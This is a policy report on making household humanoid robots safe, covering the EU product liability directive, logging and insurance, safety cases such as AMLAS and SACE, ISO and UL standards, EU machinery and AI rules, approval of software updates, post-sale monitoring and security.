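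Many countries were late to adopt the directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished adopting it. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Irish government had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

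A directive binds governments, not companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, the visitor would have to rely mainly on existing national law. The courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

The national versions also differ. German courts can order companies outside the lawsuit, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. This would help the visitor if another firm had trained the robot's model, although that firm could still withhold its trade secrets.

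### What the robot should record

The litigator on Mondaq expects lawyers to need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model. A court would need somewhat more than that to distinguish between the possible causes of the scald.

| What the court has to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Which software was running | Versions of all models, date of the update, test results from before its release |
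| What the robot could detect | Camera images, joint positions and force readings, all with times |
| Who was in control | Each handover between software and operator, and each command |
| What the operator could see | The video as she received it, the delay, the number of other robots she was supervising |
| Why the robot stopped so hard | The movement the policy proposed, any change by the safety filter, any alarm |
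| What the owner wanted | His instruction and the limits he had set |

With these records, engineers could run the old and new software on the same images and check whether last week's update caused the hard stop. Some models start each movement from random numbers, so the robot must save those too, or the replay may produce a different movement.

Constant recording would intrude on everyone in the house. A robot could instead overwrite its data every few minutes and keep only the data from just before and after a hard contact, a sudden stop or a complaint. An independent body should hold a copy, because the company has a reason to delete a log that makes it look bad. Under the directive, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Lawmakers could therefore help victims by requiring household robots to keep such logs.

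### Are these robots insured?

In 2026, nobody should assume that insurance will cover harm done by a robot that learns. According to Mondaq, an American homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably would not cover a claim that the robot had recorded her without permission. A manufacturer's policy might cover injuries, but insurers probably did not write it for products that change after sale. Most cyber policies exclude injuries. Few companies have bought cover written specifically for AI. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urged brokers to check business policies for gaps before the new product liability law took effect. Owners should ask their insurer for a written answer about what their policy covers before the robot arrives.

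Insurers also have little basis for setting a price. If a serious injury costs $500,000 on average and happens once per million hours, a robot working four hours a day would cost about $730 a year in claims. But as calculated earlier, a month of harm-free use by 1,000 robots rules out only rates above 25 per million hours. At that rate, claims would come to $18,250 a year, almost the price of a NEO.

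### Is liability enough to make companies careful?

Supporters of relying on liability argue that a company which pays for every injury will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without officials needing to know anything about the precaution. Suppose gentler braking costs $100 per robot, or $1 million for 10,000 robots. If it prevents four serious scalds at $500,000 each, the company avoids paying $2 million.

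This works only if victims get paid. If only one in four does, spending $1 million on better braking saves the company just $500,000, so it has a financial reason not to make the change. Many victims could go unpaid because they cannot trace the harm to the robot, as when someone falls ill from a chopping board that the robot wiped with a dirty cloth.

Some victims will hesitate to sue before they have seen the robot's logs. At a hearing described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the German consumer federation asked for a right to evidence before going to court. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for one, because a company that expects a court order has a reason to hand over evidence that would discourage a hopeless claim. That is plausible when the evidence favours the company, but a company with damaging evidence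 may prefer to wait and see whether the victim sues.

A company may also be unable to pay. A start-up worth $20 million has nothing left after 40 such injuries, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the next 400. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. The German consumer federation wants an industry fund if such cases become a problem. A fund helps victims, but it encourages care only if companies with dangerous robots pay more into it. Compulsory insurance would also encourage care once insurers can tell safe robots from dangerous ones.

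Courts are slow too. If a case takes three years, a company that updates its robots monthly will have released 36 more versions before the judgment. Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure had no publicly known ruling a year after he filed it.

These weaknesses are good reasons to require some approval before sale, and the EU has moved in that direction. It first planned a separate law on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the EU now relies mainly on obligations that companies must meet in advance (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

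Critics answer, with some justification, that prior approval keeps immature designs in use. If officials took six months to review each version, a company that found a braking fault would have to wait six months to fix robots already in people's homes. Rules written for today's two-legged robots could also make it harder to sell a safer design that nobody has thought of yet.

Regulators can avoid much of this by approving limits instead of designs. They could test how hard the robot can hit someone, how it stops with a full cup and whether its log works. The company could then change the software as long as the robot still passes these tests. It would need new approval only to lift a limit, for example to let the robot carry boiling water.

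Approval should not end a manufacturer's liability, because no test before sale will reveal every rare fault. The directive already takes this approach, since following the rules excuses a manufacturer only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

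## What safety assurance would require over the coming decades

Before a regulator approves a household robot's limits, someone has to show that the limits are strict enough. Companies in nuclear power, air traffic control and medical devices often have to do this with a safety case. The company makes a claim about one use in one setting, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to components that learn from data.

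### A safety case for tidying around a toddler

Suppose a company wants to claim that its 30-kilogram humanoid may tidy a living room with a toddler present. It first states the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, people and circumstances the claim covers:

- one room with a dry, level floor and a closed gate at any stairs
- toys at least as big as a tennis ball, which go into an open basket
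- no hot drinks, glass or medicines in the room
- an adult in the room, within reach of a stop button
- a top speed of 0.3 m/s
- one named version of the software

The company then lists the hazards. The robot could hit the toddler, fall on her, trap her fingers or leave something she could choke on within her reach. Each hazard needs at least one sub-claim, and the company also has to show that the conditions and protections stay in place.

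| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches her | Braking tests, tests of the person detector | It may miss a child under a blanket |
| Any contact is too gentle to injure her | Impact tests on a child-sized dummy | The contact limits come from adults |
| The robot does not fall on her | Stopping tests, push tests | Nobody knows how often its balance fails |
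| It leaves nothing dangerous within reach | Tidying trials with harmless substitutes | Robots can finish a task and leave a hazard |
| It stops when the conditions no longer hold | Tests with a cup or a second child added | It may not notice the change |
| Nobody can bypass the protections | Independent security tests | A later update may open a gap |

The first sub-claim is the easiest to quantify. At 0.3 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and weak braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs half a second and about 10 centimetres to stop. A toddler running towards it at 1 m/s covers another 50 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to react while she is at least 60 centimetres away.

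AMLAS, the University of York method that Paterson and colleagues describe, builds the safety case for a learned component in six stages. For the toddler detector, they would work as follows:

1. Define the detector's job in this robot and this room.
2. Turn the job into measurable requirements, such as detecting the toddler in 95% of images when she is within 2 metres, including in poor light.
3. Collect data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. They should include toddlers who are crawling, lying down or half hidden by a chair.
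4. Train the detector and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Test it on separate data that the developers have not used, with extra difficult cases.
6. Test it again on the robot's own computer, and monitor it in use. Developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which can make it less accurate.

The 95% in stage 2 follows Paterson and colleagues' example of a car that has to detect stop signs within 80 metres. They accept some misses because the car sees each sign in many images. If the robot takes ten images a second, it gets about ten while the toddler runs from 2 metres away to 60 centimetres away. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be about one in ten trillion. But a detector that misses a child under a blanket in one image will probably miss her in the rest. The company should therefore count missed approaches as well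 as missed images, and back up the detector with a simple proximity sensor.

Safety is harder to assure for contact because researchers cannot repeat the Mainz pain experiment on toddlers. They would have to derive limits for children from injury records and crash-test dummies. Once those limits exist, a laboratory can test the robot against them fairly quickly.

The claim about falling has little support. The Siemens robot stayed upright in all twelve communication-loss trials, but that only rules out a failure rate above about 22%. None of the trials included a toddler pulling on the robot's arm. A wheeled base would remove most of this doubt.

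The results on leaving dangerous objects behind are worse. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies for hazards before, during and after they moved an object. In 23.9% of all runs, the policy completed its task but broke a safety requirement, so a company that measured only task completion would count those runs as successes. A general reminder to be safe helped only slightly. Instructions written for each scenario made the results worse overall, and 73% of the successful runs with those instructions still broke a requirement.

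### When the living room changes

AMLAS covers one component, so York also publishes SACE, a method for the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) is the current version. Hawkins explains in the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* that engineers have to consider the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone in it. In the living room, that includes the toddler's father, who may leave to answer the door.

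It is unclear how well SACE suits homes. The abstract of the 2022 edition of the guidance names domestic environments as a possible use, but *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes the method as covering "complex but known design domains". A living room may change within an hour of the company inspecting it. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that fully describing the safe conditions could be intractable in an open world.

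The robot therefore has to detect when its conditions no longer hold, for example when a visitor puts down a cup of coffee. The failure detectors described earlier are too weak for this, and they are designed to detect failing tasks rather than broken conditions. For now, the main protection is the adult, who may not be paying attention.

AMLAS also has a gap where general-purpose robots most need assurance. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and say generative models such as large language models are not their main concern. It suits a toddler detector much better than the vision-language-action model that decides where to put the toys.

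On this evidence, no company could honestly complete the safety case for a walking humanoid in December 2026. A company could support a narrower claim, for example about a wheeled robot that tidies while the toddler is out, stops when the door opens, and leaves an adult to check the floor before the child returns. It would still have to test the door sensor and how reliably parents check the floor.

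### Who checks the argument?

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and gives engineers long lists of things to consider, including foreseeable misuse and damaged sensors. Its latest expansion, in the third edition, added autonomous trucking (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). According to The Robot Report, the standard also covers independent assessment but sets no pass mark. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

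A robot company can borrow this structure, but it needs its own lists, because a list written for cars would have no reason to include items such as stair gates or toy baskets. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the first edition used road vehicles as its example and did not specifically try to cover other applications extensively.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports criticism that safety cases handle uncertainty poorly, come with too little guidance and suffer from confirmation bias. A company that wants to sell a robot, for example, will look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

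An outside assessor should therefore try to refute the safety case and publish the doubts that remain. The company should state in advance what would make it withdraw its claim. In the living room example, it should withdraw the claim if the robot falls towards a child even once, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Which standards cover a household humanoid?

With a good standard for homes, each company would not have to invent its own tests. The standards below cover parts of the problem.

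| Standard | Subject | Covers homes? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | No | Published |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Yes | Published |
| ISO/FDIS 13482 | Service robots | Yes | Final draft, awaiting approval |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Balancing industrial robots | No | Committee draft |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles that can drive themselves | No | Third edition, 2023 |

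ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products, places open to the public, and lifting or transporting people. Meeting the standard in a factory therefore does not show that a humanoid robot is suitable for a nursery.

The closest standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO paid too little attention to the hazards of each type because there was little practical experience with such robots when it wrote the standard. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace it and cover both personal and commercial use.

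ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and its page still lists the draft at that stage. The draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). Publication in 2027 is a reasonable forecast, but the delay so far makes it uncertain.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision leaves out the hardest problem: safety depends on how the person and the robot change each other's behaviour. A toddler who discovers that the robot stops whenever she runs at it may make this a game, so she gets close to the robot more often even though the stopping function works as designed.

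Lee's main objection is that the standard sets no binding criteria or test methods for such hazards. ISO has a separate document of tests for ISO 13482, but the manufacturer decides which ones apply, so a company can leave out the test its robot would fail. Lee also says that the groups writing the standard don't systematically include older people, who are often the intended users. This matters because a robot tuned to a healthy engineer's walk may misread someone who shuffles or stops suddenly.

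Lee is less convincing when he dismisses narrow operating conditions. A robot that is safe only under well-defined conditions could still put the toys away while the family is out, and collect evidence for a broader safety claim, even if Lee is right that it is not really a domestic humanoid.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that need power to stay upright, is at the committee-draft stage. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the project began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would end in mid-2028 if there are no delays. The draft excludes household use, for which it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person always steers, even in a factory.

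China is developing its own standards. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robots that includes safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly sets out which standards to write, so buyers should ask which finalized tests a Chinese robot has passed.

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a British report that recommends basing standards for home robots on ISO 13482 and enforcing them through legislation and certification. That would help with Lee's complaint only if the law also specified the tests.

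### What the law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a manufacturer cannot approve a machine-learning system alone if the system has "self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot when a person comes close. An independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine it.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, the manufacturer must keep that data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A robot sold as able to do anything on request has no obvious "defined task", so its manufacturer would find it easier to comply by listing the chores it is permitted to do.

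The rule's effect depends on what counts as self-evolving. A detector that keeps learning in the home clearly does, but a network that stays fixed between updates may not. Regulators should include both when used to protect people, because both get their behaviour from data rather than a specification. A company can avoid the question by using a simple sensor and a conventional brake for the safety function, which would often be safer.

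The EU Machinery Regulation may not apply to every household robot, because it excludes domestic appliances that EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover. ISS, the Serbian standards body, links the revised ISO 13482 to the regulation, which suggests that standards writers expect the regulation to cover service robots. Manufacturers should confirm whether the regulation applies to a robot before they design it.

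The EU's AI Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk AI. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Negotiators also wanted machinery to follow its own regulation, with any extra AI requirements added to that regulation, so the Act may affect household robots mostly indirectly.

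The United States does not generally require companies to get federal approval before selling a household robot. Companies must report promptly to the federal product safety regulator if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. These reports can speed up a recall, but only after the robot is in people's homes. American families therefore rely more on voluntary standards, lawsuits and the company's own judgement.

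### Approving a robot that keeps changing

A safety case describes one version of a robot, but the company may release a new version a month later. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes building a system around a safety case that is updated as the system changes, and doing some of the checks during use instead of during development. For the tidying robot, the company could link each piece of evidence to a software version. If an update changed the network that moves the arms, the evidence about leaving toys safely would not count until the company repeated those tests. Hardware measurements, such as the motors' top speed, would still count.

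Different updates need different treatment:

- A company should be able to tighten a limit at once, for example by banning a chore after an accident.
- It may change the policy within the approved limits after repeating the affected tests and trying the update on a small part of the fleet.
- An outside assessor should approve any update that loosens a limit or alters a safety mechanism.

Suppose the company first sends an update to 100 of its 10,000 robots. If they each work four hours a day, they run for a total of 2,800 hours in a week. A week without a hard bump would rule out hard-bump rates above about one per 930 hours. Such a trial would catch a badly broken update early, though not one that causes rare injuries.

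The repeated tests should cover more than the chore that changed. Tsai and colleagues use a robot carrying a hot drink to illustrate five places where new conditions can arise. A chair may block its path, a new task may arrive while it still holds the cup, a command may specify an unsafe speed, a component may fail to detect a person, or the floor may be more slippery than expected. A company could test each update against all five.

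The company should widen the robot's operating conditions in stages, as Waymo did with its cars. The tidying robot could first work in an empty room, then among adults, then with the toddler behind a low barrier, and only later with her on the same floor. The company should not treat success with adults as proof that the robot is safe around toddlers, who grab, climb and hide. The robot should also enforce each restriction itself, because a busy parent may forget which chores the current version allows.

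### Watching robots after sale

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it is running and triggers a fallback if the component breaks a requirement. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still right. One team applied AMLAS to an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Hospital use revealed hazardous conditions that the designers had not identified, and the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

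Offline monitoring is essential in homes with children. A baby who crawls in March may climb onto the sofa by September, so the old safety case may no longer apply even though the robot and the room haven't changed. The robot should ask the family to confirm its operating conditions every few months and return to tighter limits if the family doesn't.

*Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) explains that an organisation has to change its safety management when it brings in an autonomous system, partly because staff may get too close to it. A workplace such as a care service can assign someone to make these changes, but a family has no safety manager, so the robot's maker has to do most of the work.

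One company's monitoring will miss hazards that other companies have found. If a robot in Lyon pulls a lamp cord and tips over a pitcher, every manufacturer should be testing cords within weeks. That requires a shared register of injuries and serious near misses. Each report should state the task, the software version, who was in control, and whether a child or frail person was present. It should leave out the family's name and any video of their home. If the robot that kicked the girl at the Hubei museum was a humanoid, a compulsory register could have corrected the makers' statement that they knew of no serious injuries.

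Serious cases also need an independent investigator with the right to secure the logs and examine the robot. The investigator should find causes and recommend changes, separately from any court that decides who pays, because operators who expect to be blamed have a reason to hide mistakes that other operators need to know about. The investigator should also be able to recommend restricting every robot with the same faulty component, whichever company sold it.

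### Security as part of safety

The safety of a connected robot depends on who can control it. If an intruder could raise the robot's speed limit, the braking calculation for the toddler would no longer hold. Ryan Calo, a technology law scholar, warns in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) that someone else designed and controls the technology in a person's home.

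Security therefore needs its own branch in the safety case. Companies can argue for it using the same structure of claims and evidence, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains. They would have to show that the robot accepts only authentic updates, that it limits and records remote access, and that its physical stop button works without a network.

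Tsai and colleagues point out that an authorised command can still be physically unsafe. The robot should therefore refuse to exceed its limits whether the request comes from a stranger, the owner or the company's own operator. The policy and the remote-control software should not be able to change those limits.

Robots also have to stay secure after they are sold. A robot may work for ten years, but the start-up that made it may close after three. Before release, the company should say how long it will provide security updates and what will happen afterwards. Once updates stop, the robot should lose its remote access and keep only the functions that are safe offline. If none are, it should shut down, and a family that relies on it for care needs enough notice to arrange a replacement.

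### What has to come first

Some of these steps depend on others. For example, investigators cannot compare accidents without logs. The table lists the steps in a workable order. All its dates are forecasts, and the later ones are little better than guesses.

| Forecast period | Step | Why it comes then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, before wide sale | Fixed limits, stop buttons, logs, secure updates, an incident register | Later steps need the records, and missing hardware is hard to add |
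| 2027 to 2031 | Contact limits for children, compulsory home tests, rules for balancing robots in homes | Assessors need a pass mark |
| Early to mid-2030s | Gradual approval around toddlers and frail people | Fleets will have data from simpler conditions |
| Late 2030s or after | Claims covering many chores and many kinds of home | Each new combination needs evidence |

The 2031 date for balancing robots is based on ISO finishing its industrial standard in mid-2028 and then spending three more years on a version for homes. That is optimistic, because none of the ISO drafts described here is for a home version.

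How long it would take to gather evidence about safety around toddlers depends on the size of the fleets. Suppose 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, and 5% of those hours are in homes with toddlers. Collecting three million hours there would take about 1,500 days, or just over four years, even if hours from every software version counted. Small, closely supervised trials would have to come first.

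Better AI could shorten parts of this process by finding hazards faster, writing harder tests and making the robots more capable, but observing a year of use in real homes would still take a year. A serious accident could also change the schedule by bringing stricter laws or ending public support for the robots.

Robot makers may never be able to prove that a robot can safely do any task in any home, because nobody can list all the conditions the proof would have to cover. Regulators can still approve a robot now for a narrower use, such as tidying an empty room, if its maker proves it is safe for that use. They can then require new evidence before it works around a toddler.
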